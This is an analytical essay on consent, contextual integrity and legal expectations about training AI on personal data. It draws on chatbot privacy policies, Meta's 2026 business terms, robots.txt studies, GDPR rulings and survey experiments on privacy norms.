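2. A user types a request. An AI agent separates it into the thing to work from (a song, say), the change the user wants (a different voice) and any details about quality, audience or purpose.
3. The agent picks out each specific work or person in the request, and a second agent looks them up in the registry.
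4. The model produces the output only if the request meets every condition. A work or rights holder missing from the registry counts as a refusal.

In one example, a user asks for "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice. Grimes's entry allows people to combine her voice with their own recordings, but not with someone else's song, so the system refuses and suggests a change. The song has no entry, which alone would have been enough for the system to refuse.

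This does much to solve the problem of unknown later uses, at least for outputs that draw on a specific work or person. A singer doesn't have to predict every use in advance, because the system checks each request against her current conditions. Those conditions closely resemble a contextual integrity analysis. On the forum, similar conditions would let the woman distinguish uses by recipient and purpose, allowing a search tool for other patients and refusing a tool for screening employees. In effect, each person would write the informational norms for her own data.

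The other problems remain. Hutiri and colleagues accept that consent to training stays binary, so the woman would still face the original question before the model was trained on her post. Their check also works only when a request refers to something specific. If someone asks a chatbot how it feels to stop taking lithium, the request names nobody, but the answer could still contain the woman's sentences. Her sister holds no rights in the post and would have no entry in the registry. Nobody would learn from the scheme how large the risk of memorisation is.

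The paper also raises practical doubts about the scheme. It needs one database that the whole industry will use. Nobody has established how accurately software can check the conditions, co-owners of a song may disagree, and famous artists may gain more than obscure ones. The researchers work at Sony AI. Music is a favourable case because it has named works and long-established rules about who owns them, which a support forum lacks.

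### What six chatbot companies' policies permit

King and colleagues examined the documents that govern conversations with six American chatbots. They chose the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that by some estimates held nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They started from each company's main privacy policy, followed the links, and opened new accounts to find the documents a user would see. They found 28 documents and coded them by hand, largely against the requirements of California's privacy law.

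The policies date from May 2025, but the researchers also took account of a later change by Anthropic. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on conversations only if users opted in. It then began training on them unless users opted out. After that change, all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default.

| Company and chatbot | Trained on chats by default in 2025 | Way to opt out | Kept chats indefinitely |
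| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon (Nova) | Apparently, according to a notice in the chat window | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, from September | Yes | No |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes, though King and colleagues also call the route unclear | No |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column describes each company's general practice. All six appeared to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly to investigate safety problems or check quality. Anthropic normally kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise.

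Some of these findings are firmer than others. Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on the notice in the chat window saying that the company might use interactions to improve its AI models. They also concluded that four companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google did so for teenagers who had opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and didn't mention treating teenagers differently, so the researchers inferred that they trained on teenagers' chats too. The inference is reasonable, but a company could have excluded those chats without announcing it.

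There is stronger evidence that users couldn't easily learn what they had agreed to. In nearly every case, the researchers found important practices in secondary documents that the main policy left out. For OpenAI alone, they had to read six documents. Companies usually email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about revisions to the secondary documents. Even the researchers, whose job was to read these documents, found them hard to work through.

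Companies treated business customers differently from consumers, generally excluding their data from training unless they opted in. Business customers often have lawyers and some power to negotiate, so their terms may be a better guide to what people accept when they understand what they are agreeing to. A law firm has duties to its clients that someone asking about a recipe doesn't have, so the comparison is imperfect. But many consumers ask about their health or their marriages, and they may want confidentiality just as much.

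### What a default setting can reveal

King and colleagues argue that leaving training switched on is weak evidence that users accept it, because most users never change default settings, especially when a setting affects something they can't see. OpenAI also labelled its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which makes switching it off feel selfish.

Suppose 95% of users leave training on and 5% switch it off. The company could conclude little from this, because the acceptance rate among people who made a choice depends on how many noticed the setting.

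| Users who noticed the setting | Left it on after noticing | Acceptance among those who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95% of all users | 95% |
| 50% | 45% of all users | 90% |
| 10% | 5% of all users | 50% |
| 5% | None | 0% |

The company sees the same 95% in every row. It could learn more by surveying users or by requiring everyone to answer the question before they can continue.

An opt-in setting, by contrast, undercounts the people who are willing. If only one user in ten notices it and half of those accept, 5% will join, although perhaps half of all users would have been willing. Neither setting measures acceptance well, but an opt-out rule lets the company use the data of people who object, while an opt-in rule leaves out people who wouldn't have minded and who lose very little as a result. King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require opt-in for this kind of training,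 and a developer who cares about what contributors think is fair has the same reason to prefer it.

The companies' legal arguments also weaken the claim that users have consented. The companies that mentioned European data protection law all relied on "legitimate interest", a ground for using data that doesn't require consent.

### Meta's terms of October 2026

In October 2026 Meta tried to change the terms for its business accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI*, compared the new text with the March 2024 version. The old terms covered only content that a business shared, posted or uploaded in connection with Meta's products. The new clause authorised Meta to crawl websites "associated with your products or services" and to use what it found to develop and train its own products.

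The clause therefore reached material that the businesses had never given to Meta. It wasn't limited to new pages, so it would have covered an article or customer review that had been online for years. It also covered any web address that became available through users' activity on Meta's services. If a member of the bipolar forum had posted a link to it on Facebook, the clause could arguably have included the forum. Rijo noted that Meta's text contained no explanation of how a business could give permission for websites it doesn't run. The only way to refuse was to stop using Meta's business products.

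The change never took effect. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that the journalism site Nieman Lab first covered the terms on 15 October, two weeks before they were due to start. The next day Meta deleted the word "train" and limited the uses to "advertising and business products". It later postponed the start date by three weeks and promised to consult publishers. Courts in Norway and Brazil issued preliminary injunctions against the terms, and the British competition authority opened an investigation. On 5 November Meta postponed the change indefinitely.

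Meta said that critics had misread its purpose. In the Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, a spokesman said that Meta wanted accurate information about products for sale so that its advertisements would be correct, and that the update was "not about scraping news sites". That purpose fits the norms of advertising well, since a shop that pays Meta to advertise a coat presumably wants the price to be right. But the original clause allowed far more than this purpose required, and a business had to accept all of it or leave.

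Publishers argued that agreement on those conditions wouldn't have been consent. The head of the Association of American Publishers accused Meta of abusing its market power by "compelling such consent". Norwegian media companies wanted a separate, voluntary, paid agreement before anyone used their journalism in AI products, and a promise that Meta wouldn't make publishers less visible for refusing. Under those terms, a publisher could refuse without losing its audience.

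The episode also supports the case for terms of service. Because Meta published the text in advance, reporters could show it to three legal experts, and opponents had specific wording to challenge. Notice worked within a month, although hardly any of the affected businesses are likely to have read the clause. It worked because they included newspapers, which had lawyers, trade associations and a way to reach the public.

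When Meta paused its new AI training terms, Cole (2026), in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*, quoted its notice that "our existing terms remain in effect". Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, reported that the existing advertising terms already let the company crawl advertisers' sites, including for training. Advertisers had therefore already agreed to something close to the practice that caused the uproar, though few people may have noticed. This suggests that accepting terms doesn't show what people find acceptable.

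Ordinary users are in a weaker position than publishers. The Associated Press noted that Meta can already use their public posts to train AI. Some of those posts date from years before Meta had a chatbot, so the people who wrote them could not have agreed at the time to train one. People in Britain and the European Union can object to this use, but Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, found no such option in the settings when connecting from the United States. An American and a Belgian may have posted the same kind of holiday photograph for the same kind of friends. Their choices differ because of where they live, so the difference is not evidence of what either of them thinks is fair.

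### What websites permit, and for whom

Much training data comes from websites whose visitors never made an agreement with an AI developer. A developer might look to the site's owner for permission instead. Owners state their wishes in terms of service and in robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site particular crawlers may visit. The file follows a convention that began in 1994 as a guideline, and crawlers can ignore it.

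*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines consent and terms of service in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions from the DataComp project. CommonPool had more than two million downloads by July 2025. The researchers studied small samples of the collection with English captions, and two of them read and classified the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images.

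The researchers found that 60% of the images from those 50 domains came from sites whose terms prohibited scraping. This figure covers about 2.1 million images, so it doesn't describe all 12.8 billion. The 50 domains supplied about 44% of the images that the researchers could still reach in that sample, so at least a quarter of those reachable images came from domains that prohibited scraping (60% of 44% is about 26%). The smaller domains might be stricter or more permissive.

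Sites that banned scraping without mentioning AI accounted for 57% of the images, while sites that explicitly banned both scraping and AI use accounted for only 3%. A company may forbid scraping to stop competitors from copying its catalogue or to protect its servers. A developer should still take that refusal seriously, but it doesn't establish what the owner thinks about AI training.

The robots.txt files are more informative, because an owner can name particular crawlers. Of the images from sites whose files mentioned OpenAI's crawler, 93% were on sites that shut it out completely. For Anthropic's crawler, the share was practically 100%, but no file that mentioned Google's image search crawler excluded it completely. Evidently, some owners who want people to find their pictures through a search engine don't want them used to build an image generator. Contextual integrity would predict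 this kind of distinction between recipients. However, the counts for Anthropic's crawler and Google's are nearly identical, at about 224,000 images each, so one large site may account for much of the contrast.

These refusals often had no effect on the dataset. CommonPool consists of captions and links, and anyone who wants the images has to download them with a separate program. That program doesn't normally identify itself as OpenAI's or Anthropic's crawler, so a ban on those crawlers doesn't stop it. Many files also banned the crawler of Common Crawl, the web archive from which CommonPool took its links. Common Crawl obeys such bans, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added them after the archive had copied their pages. If so, the dataset kept linking to images after their owners had withdrawn permission.

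*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, studied the same signals in text datasets. It found that websites were rapidly restricting the use of their text for AI, and that a site's terms often contradicted its robots.txt file. Technical groups have since proposed more precise signals. Hutiri and colleagues list several, including one from the internet company Cloudflare and a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which let an owner treat training differently from other uses. Better signals won't help much if crawlers ignore them, and research from 2025 found that crawlers complied less as the instructions became stricter, that many rarely checked robots.txt, and that some falsely identified themselves as crawlers with more access.

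Even perfect compliance with a site's rules could miss what contributors accept, because the site's owner writes the rules and other people write most of the content. Lee and colleagues note that the people who maintain websites often don't own the data there. Nearly half of the image links from the 50 domains led to a storage or hosting company. Such a company's terms reveal little about the page where a picture appeared, and even less about the photographer or the people in the picture.

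A site owner's interests can also conflict with those of its contributors. An owner may forbid scraping in order to sell the same posts. King and colleagues mention press reports that Google licensed data from the discussion site Reddit for training. Such a deal gives the developer the company's permission, but it doesn't show that the people who wrote the posts regard the sale as fair. An owner may also ban all AI crawlers from a site used by an amateur photographer who would love to contribute to an image generator. The owner of the bipolar forum could therefore allow or refuse the use of its posts without consulting any patients, and neither decision would show how the members feel.

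### Where contextual integrity places consent

Nissenbaum holds that consent is only one transmission principle among several. If she is right, the norms of each context determine when someone has to ask for consent, whom they have to ask and what that consent can authorise.

In some contexts, people can share information without consent. A newspaper can print a minister's speech in parliament without permission, because the speech is meant for public debate. Training a model on the official record of that speech would be easy to defend for similar reasons. Physicians must report certain diseases even if the patient refuses.

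In other cases, consent is essential. A doctor who wants to publish a patient's photograph in a medical journal has to ask the patient, because agreeing to treatment doesn't cover publication. Similarly, someone who describes a rash to a chatbot wants advice, and a developer who wants to keep the conversation for training is asking for something else. Using Grimes's voice also clearly requires consent, because people closely associate a voice with its owner and a singer earns a living from hers.

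Sometimes even sincere consent isn't enough. In many countries, voters are not allowed to show anyone their completed ballot, even if they want to. If voters could prove how they voted, an employer or a violent husband could demand that proof, and the secrecy that protects everyone would disappear. One voter's consent doesn't solve this because the harm falls on other people and on the election itself.

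The forum has some of the same features. If every current member agreed to the training, the developer would have answered the objection that it took their words without asking. An evaluator would still have to consider the husbands and sisters, and whether new members would write as openly once they knew an AI company was reading. Some researchers have suggested that groups could give consent collectively, which might suit a forum better than asking thousands of members separately, but relatives outside the forum would still need protection.

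A developer can still learn a good deal from individual choices if it distinguishes between them. Switching off a setting or blocking a crawler in a robots.txt file takes effort, so a person who does it almost certainly objects to something, and the developer should normally keep that person's own data out of training. An explicit yes to a particular use is good evidence that the person accepts that use. Leaving a setting alone takes no effort, so a person who has neither refused nor agreed may approve, object or never have heard of the practice. The developer needs some other way to find out what that person would consider fair.

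## What does the law count as a reasonable expectation about AI training?

European law lets a developer train on the data of people who have neither agreed nor refused. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lists several legal grounds for using personal data. Consent and "legitimate interests" are two of them, and neither ranks above the other. A developer that relies on legitimate interests must weigh its own aims against the interests of the people whose data it uses, taking into account what those people could reasonably expect.

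### The three steps

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. In Opinion 28/2024, it explained how they should apply this ground to AI models (EDPB, 2024). A developer must pass all three steps of a test to rely on it.

1. The developer's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, as opposed to speculative. Building a chatbot that assists users can qualify.
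2. The training must be necessary for that interest. If the developer could achieve the same purpose without personal data, or in some other less intrusive way, it fails here.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest.

A developer who wanted to train a chatbot on the forum post about lithium would easily pass the first step. At the second step, a regulator could point out that medical textbooks contain the same facts, and the developer would reply that a chatbot also has to learn how patients talk. The outcome would probably depend on the third step, the balancing test.

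In the balancing test, regulators consider benefits as well as harms, including how sensitive the data is, how much is collected and whether the people are children. The EDPB warns that people may censor themselves if indiscriminate scraping makes them feel watched. Nissenbaum's third layer includes the same concern.

Under a recital (an explanatory passage) in the GDPR, it matters whether people could reasonably expect the use of their data "at the time and in the context of the collection". The EDPB lists several factors for judging this, and most correspond to some part of contextual integrity.

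| Factor in Opinion 28/2024 | Closest part of contextual integrity | The lithium post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relationship between the person and the developer | Sender and recipient | None |
| Nature of the service and setting of the collection | Context | A support forum for patients |
| Whether the data was public, who made it public, and the site's privacy settings | Transmission principle | Public; the woman posted it, but her sister didn't |
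| Possible later uses of the model | Use, the proposed sixth parameter | Almost anything |
| Whether people know that their data is online | None | She knows, but her husband and sister may not |

The EDPB gives these factors no fixed weights and leaves regulators to judge each case. In the forum example, most of the factors count against the developer.

A developer who would otherwise fail the balancing test can add safeguards. The developer could replace names with invented ones, wait between collecting the data and training on it so that people have time to act, or let anyone opt out unconditionally beforehand. An unconditional opt-out would go further than the GDPR's ordinary right to object, which requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation and lets the developer override them on compelling grounds. For scraping, the EDPB suggests leaving out websites on especially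 sensitive subjects and websites that refuse crawlers. A developer who followed the first suggestion would probably skip the bipolar forum entirely.

### Meta and its European users

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which leads EU supervision of many large technology companies, that it planned to train a language model on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta announced the plan on 10 June but paused it that month after the DPC raised concerns. The DPC then asked the EDPB for the opinion.

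Meta returned with a revised plan to start training on 27 May 2025. According to the DPC (2025), the company had notified all users, simplified its objection form, and updated its measures for removing identifying details and filtering the model's output. The plan excluded private posts. The DPC let the training proceed and required Meta to report on the safeguards in October. Euronews (2025) reported that regulators in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg had already warned users to object if they didn't want their posts used.

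A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reported, and later published its reasons.

The court accepted that developing an AI product was a legitimate interest. On necessity, heise's *Urgent decision* reports that the court found no less intrusive method that would be equally effective, because training required large amounts of data that nobody could reliably anonymise in full.

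In weighing the interests, the court focused on the consequences for users and on what they could expect. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* explains that the court treated posts differently depending on their date. It found that users could reasonably expect the training at least from the announcement of 10 June 2024, but it couldn't establish any such expectation for earlier posts.

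Meta won on the earlier posts as well. The court reasoned that they were already public, so disclosing them caused no additional harm. It acknowledged other risks from AI models, but gave Meta credit for de-identifying the data and for letting users exclude their posts by objecting or making them private.

Suppose a German user posted one holiday photograph in 2012 and another in July 2024. On the court's reasoning, the user could reasonably expect AI training only for the second, but Meta could use both. The lack of that expectation for the older photograph therefore counted against Meta but did not decide the case. The chance to opt out probably mattered more for the older photograph, and it would have helped only if the user noticed the notification.

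People mentioned in users' posts were in a worse position. The GDPR generally bans the use of sensitive information, such as health data, but makes an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves. heise's *Cologne ruling* reports that the court applied this exception to users who revealed such facts about themselves in public posts. For sensitive facts about someone else, the judges thought the ban would apply only once that person asked for removal, though they weren't entirely sure.

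If a court applied this rule to the forum, the woman's sister would first have to discover a pseudonymous post about her own illness. Contextual integrity instead requires whoever passes the diagnosis on to an AI company to justify doing so, because the sister told the woman about it as a relative.

The ruling is an uncertain guide to other cases. It was final only in the urgent proceedings, and the parties could still bring a full case. A developer who scrapes strangers' websites would also find it much harder to provide the notices and objection forms that helped Meta.

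The EU's highest court had been more sceptical of Meta in 2023, in a case that wasn't about training generative AI. The EDPB notes that the court doubted "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests when the processing was extensive and users couldn't reasonably expect it, particularly if they were children. Regulators are still examining the question, and the DPC (2026) lists an inquiry, announced in 2025, into X's use of Europeans' personal data to train generative AI.

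### A proposed change that is not yet law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Its postponement of deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but its proposed amendments to the GDPR's rules on AI training had not become law by December 2026.

National governments disagreed for most of the year about adding an article on AI training. In April they opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed a negotiating position that included such an article. The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expected that to happen in February 2027. After that, the institutions have to negotiate a final text.

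The Council's new Article 88bis would state that developers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many already do, and that the balancing test would remain because it is part of that legal ground. The right to object would remain too. Developers could not deliberately collect sensitive data. If they found some in their training data, they would have to delete it or, where that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output. A developer would struggle to describe the health data in a bipolar support forum as incidental, so the ban on deliberately collecting sensitive data might protect the forum better than the balancing test would.

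Critics read the article differently. In *AI* (2026), a statement from the Austrian privacy group noyb, Max Schrems said that AI companies' profits "would typically trump" Europeans' right to privacy. The group argues that the article would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. That claim goes too far if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test survives. But the critics may be right about the practical effect, because a regulator could hesitate to rule against a use that legislators had singled out for approval.

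Another criticism comes from ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, which predates the October text. It argues that people generally don't expect developers to train on their data, and that a proper balancing test should count this against the developer. It adds that objecting achieves little once training is over, since there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a model.

### Where public information falls outside the law

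Many American state privacy laws exempt "publicly available information", so they require no balancing for public posts. California's definition includes information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. The lithium post fits that description, so a developer could train on it without showing that the training was necessary or that the woman expected it.

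In California, the exemption doesn't cover biometric information, such as a faceprint, that a business collects without the person's knowledge. It can cover information that someone else has disclosed, but only if the person it concerns hadn't restricted it to a specific audience. A sister who shared her diagnosis in confidence could argue that she had restricted it. The woman who wrote the post could not, since she chose a forum that anyone can read.

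Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act lets organisations use publicly available personal data without consent, but only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. This wording is closer to a normative expectation than the European recital is.

### Should the law regulate the training data or the output?

The American legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog oppose treating public data as free for anyone to take. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), they argue that mass scraping conflicts with nearly every major principle of privacy law, including consent, transparency, and limits on how much data an organisation collects and on using it for new purposes. They accept that scraping also makes search engines, archives and valuable research possible.

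Their best argument is that most privacy rights depend on people knowing who holds their data. The woman in the forum can ask its owner to delete her post, but she can't ask a developer she has never heard of, or everyone who gets a copy from that developer. The posts were also relatively safe while only occasional visitors read them, and mass copying removes that protection.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, took the opposing side in March 2026, arguing for regulating what AI systems output instead of what developers train them on. The case is strongest where training reveals nothing about anyone. If a chatbot learns from the woman's post only that lithium can make people's hands shake, banning the post's use in training would protect nobody from exposure and could make the chatbot less helpful to other patients. A rule against revealing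 someone's diagnosis, or inferring it for an employer, would target the harm itself. Outsiders can also test a chatbot's answers, whereas developers often keep their training data secret.

Output rules aren't enough on their own, however, because they don't apply to the developer's stored copy of the forum and they depend on filters that can miss a family secret. Under the EDPB's approach, a developer has to justify collecting the data and can also count output filters in its favour.

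This disagreement is partly about whether collecting data can wrong someone when no harm follows. On an output-only view, a developer who copies the forum and then abandons the project has done nothing that the law should regulate. Under contextual integrity, the copying still needs a justification, though a fairly modest one might be enough if the developer deleted the copy immediately.

### Can a company create the expectation by announcing its plans?

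The European recital is mainly about prediction, since it concerns whether people can expect that a use "may take place". Several of the EDPB's factors also concern what people can foresee, including whether they understand what AI models can do. The Cologne court's cut-off date makes sense only if "expect" means "predict". An announcement on 10 June 2024 could change what users thought Meta would do without giving them any new reason to think Meta should do it.

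The EDPB says that meeting the GDPR's transparency requirements isn't enough to make a use of people's data expected, though failing to inform them can make it unexpected. A sentence about training in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily create an expectation either.

In most cases, a purely predictive standard would give the same result as this seemingly normative one, because a policy that hardly anyone reads doesn't change what people predict. The results differ when everyone has read the notice. Suppose Meta announced that it would train on private messages, and every user saw the announcement. Users would now expect the training in the predictive sense, but under a normative standard they could object as strongly as before, just as publishers objected to Meta's business terms in October 2026 because they had read them.

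European law has two protections against a company that tries to change expectations in this way. First, the recital refers to the time of collection, so an announcement today can't change what people expected when they posted a photograph in 2012. Second, expectations are only one part of the balance. Even if the notice about private messages had led users to expect the training, a regulator could still rule against it because of its effects on them and on the people they wrote about.

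A notice can sometimes also change what is fair. If a new forum told patients before they joined that it would use their posts to build a tool for other patients, those who joined would have accepted this as one of its rules, since they could easily have gone elsewhere. Someone who has spent 15 years on Facebook and has all their friends there gives up much more by leaving, so staying after an announcement is much weaker evidence of acceptance.

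The Cologne court identified a date from which users could have expected the training. It would take a survey to find out how many of them actually expected it, and how many of those thought it was fair.

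## What do survey experiments show about people's expectations?

A survey that asks only whether people mind companies using their data is hard to interpret. One respondent may picture a hospital studying depression, and another a data broker selling lists of depressed people. Contextual integrity implies that these cases deserve different answers, so researchers using the theory usually describe one information flow at a time and ask people to rate it.

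### How a factorial vignette study works

A factorial vignette is a short scenario in which researchers vary several details at random. For example, a patient's medical record might go to a specialist or an advertiser, with or without the patient's permission, which makes four possible scenarios. A computer picks scenarios at random for each respondent, who rates how appropriate each one is from 0 to 100. Researchers then compare the ratings to learn how the recipient and the patient's permission affect what people find appropriate.

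Because the choice is random, about half of the specialist scenarios include permission, and so do about half of the advertiser scenarios. If the advertiser scenarios get much lower ratings on average, permission can't explain the difference.

Researchers then estimate all the effects together with a regression:

rating = baseline + effects of the details that differ from the baseline + respondent's general tendency + random error

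In a hypothetical example, the baseline is a specialist with permission, which people rate 80 on average. If an advertiser lowers the rating by 50 and a lack of permission lowers it by 20, the model predicts 10 for an advertiser without permission. The term for the respondent's general tendency accounts for people who rate everything high or low. This version assumes that the effects add up. If permission matters more for advertisers than for specialists, the model needs an extra term, called an interaction.

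Each added detail multiplies the number of scenarios, so four details with two options each give 16. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes an experiment that used only half of its 16 combinations, chosen so that researchers could still estimate the main effects. Other researchers collect a very large number of ratings. In Martin's survey on mobile apps, 1,915 people rated 77,480 vignettes, or about 40 each.

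Vignettes also let researchers study situations that they couldn't ethically create, such as the leak of a patient's diagnosis to an advertiser.

### Who receives the data, and why

Before chatbots, survey experiments had already undermined two common ways of measuring people's views on privacy. One was to ask which types of information they consider sensitive. The other, devised by Alan Westin, sorted people into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". Westin's categories supported notice and choice, because if people differ so much, it seems sensible to let each person decide.

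In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) asked 569 people how well various scenarios met their privacy expectations. In each scenario, an actor collected a type of information for some use. Ratings for sensitive information depended heavily on who received it and what they did with it. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) later gave language models the same kind of scenarios.

Westin's categories mattered much less. Even "unconcerned" respondents rated the scenarios, on average, as failing to meet their privacy expectations, and people in all the categories largely agreed about what violates privacy. That agreement is encouraging for anyone who hopes to base a standard on shared norms. But "met their privacy expectations" is ambiguous, because a cynic who assumes that every company sells data could truthfully answer that a sale met expectations.

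In their later work, Martin and Nissenbaum asked about appropriateness instead. One study covered information that American governments often hold in open files, such as marital status, criminal standing and property ownership. According to an abstract reposted by The Living Library, they varied the recipient (a bank, an employer or a friend, for example), the subject and the source. According to their summary in *What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020), people readily shared "private" information in the right circumstances and had finely graded expectations about information in public records. This supports the objection to treating every public web page as free to use for AI training.

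The 2020 article also reports a survey about location tracking with a nationally representative sample of 1,500 people. Respondents reacted far more strongly when the data revealed a place, such as home or work, than when a scenario mentioned only GPS coordinates. The length of the tracking stopped mattering once the scenario stated what someone could infer from the tracking. Data brokers consistently got the worst ratings.

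Surveys about AI could have the same problem as survey questions that give a location as coordinates instead of naming the place. Coordinates can identify a hospital, but few people will think of the hospital unless the scenario mentions it. The phrase "training future AI models" may be just as technical, leaving most readers to guess what could happen to their words.

Martin and Nissenbaum also don't try to evaluate the norms themselves. A survey of this kind can help identify a norm, but it can't establish that the norm is good.

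### Thirty scenarios for 300 ChatGPT users

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to conversations with ChatGPT. Its participants were 300 adults in the United States who used ChatGPT at least monthly, with higher shares of men, Democrats and graduates than the country as a whole. Each participant read 30 vignettes in which another organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random between vignettes.

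| Detail | Options | Closest part of contextual integrity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | Big tech company, hospital, government agency, insurance company, university computer scientist, university social scientist, charitable foundation | Recipient |
| Recipient's location | United States, European Union, China | Recipient |
| Purpose | Personalising advertising, improving the user experience with AI, training future AI models, building a public dataset for AI researchers, studying AI's risks to society, predicting human behaviour, assessing mental health, fighting terrorism | Use, the proposed sixth parameter |
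| Conversations | All of them, or only those about work, social life, health, or legal and ethical questions | Information type |
| Notice | Asked for consent in advance, informed of the collection, not informed | Transmission principle |
| Anonymisation | Yes or no | Transmission principle, according to Tran and colleagues |
| Removal of identifying information | Yes or no | Transmission principle, according to Tran and colleagues |

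Respondents rated each vignette from 0 to 100 on two statements, that this was an appropriate use of their data and that it would concern them. The seven details have 10,080 possible combinations, and the survey collected 9,000 ratings for each statement, so many combinations never appeared. The regression still works because it estimates the average effect of each option rather than each combination, and each of the seven recipients appeared about 1,300 times.

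The average rating for appropriateness was 37.6, well below the midpoint of 50. For concern it was 67.3. Only the safeguards made a detectable difference. In the baseline scenario, an American hospital receives all of someone's conversations to improve the user experience with AI. The person was asked for consent, and the conversations are anonymised and stripped of identifying information. The estimates give these predictions for appropriateness:

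| Safeguards in the baseline scenario | Calculation | Predicted rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 41.38 | 41.4 |
| Not anonymised | 41.38 − 1.36 | 40.0 |
| Identifying information left in | 41.38 − 2.03 | 39.4 |
| Person not informed | 41.38 − 4.15 | 37.2 |
| None | 41.38 − 1.36 − 2.03 − 4.15 | 33.8 |

All the safeguards together raise the predicted score by about 7.5 points, but the best-protected scenario still falls almost 9 points short of the midpoint. If a big tech company receives the conversations to train future AI models, the predicted score is about 42 with every safeguard and 35 with none, so the average user in this sample leaned against the sharing in either case.

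Tran and colleagues' estimates support the value of being informed more clearly than the value of being asked in advance, which they emphasise. Leaving people uninformed lowered the rating by 4 points, but informing them without asking for consent scored only 0.4 points below asking, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference may be small because the vignettes described people as "asked for consent" without saying whether they had agreed. Some respondents may have imagined being asked, refusing, and having their conversations shared anyway.

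The published version has the same errors as the preprint:

- For people who were informed, the table of estimates gives a t-statistic of −5.42. This statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and −0.37 divided by 0.71 is −0.52.
- The appropriateness figures for China and the European Union exactly repeat those for big tech companies and university computer scientists.
- The effect of leaving out anonymisation has a p-value below 0.001, although its t-statistic of −2.36 corresponds to about 0.02.
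- The results section names only consent and anonymisation as affecting appropriateness, although the table also shows a significant effect for identifying information.

A rough calculation also gives reason to doubt the location figures. If every option came up equally often, the estimates should reproduce the average rating. They do for concern, but for appropriateness they give 38.8 instead of 37.6, which is consistent with a mistake in the location rows. These errors don't change the main finding about safeguards, but the table can't support the claim that location made no difference to appropriateness.

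### Why might the recipient and purpose not matter?

Tran and colleagues had predicted more concern about insurers and big tech companies, but they found no detectable differences among recipients, among purposes, or between conversations about health and those about work. As a purpose, training future AI models scored 0.4 points below improving the user experience, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher. The survey was therefore large enough to detect a big average effect.

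People may apply a single rule to chatbot conversations, that nobody else should have them. Tran and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and other survey answers partly support it. About 82% of respondents called the conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, putting them above emails and social media posts but below text messages and phone calls.

However, the same people distinguished clearly between uses of their chat history when they answered separate questions about it.

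| Use of chat history | Average willingness (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- |
| More personalised answers from chatbots | 62.9 |
| Better search results | 47.7 |
| Better product recommendations | 46.9 |
| Content moderation on the person's social media | 32.6 |
| Making the person's social media posts more popular | 26.6 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 36 points, nearly five times the combined effect of the safeguards. But these questions measure willingness rather than appropriateness, and the uses they describe promise the respondent a benefit, which most of the vignettes don't. Tran and colleagues also added the questions after registering their study plan. Still, people who accept one use of their chats and reject another are not applying a single rule to every use.

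The vignettes may instead have hidden distinctions that people do make. Respondents had to read 30 of them, each about 60 words long and different from the last in only a few phrases. In one pilot, Tran and colleagues made people spend at least five seconds on each vignette, but they dropped the rule because it noticeably lengthened the survey and annoyed participants. Apparently some people had been spending less than five seconds on a vignette, too little time to read 60 words carefully. Random combinations also produced some odd stories, such as a Chinese hospital using conversations about someone's job to fight terrorism, or anonymised conversations that still contained identifying information.

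Averaging can also hide distinctions. In this invented example, people approve when a hospital assesses mental health and when a tech company personalises advertising, but not when a hospital personalises advertising or a tech company assesses mental health.

| Recipient | Assessing mental health | Personalising advertising | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | 55 | 25 | 40 |
| Big tech company | 25 | 55 | 40 |
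| Average | 40 | 40 | 40 |

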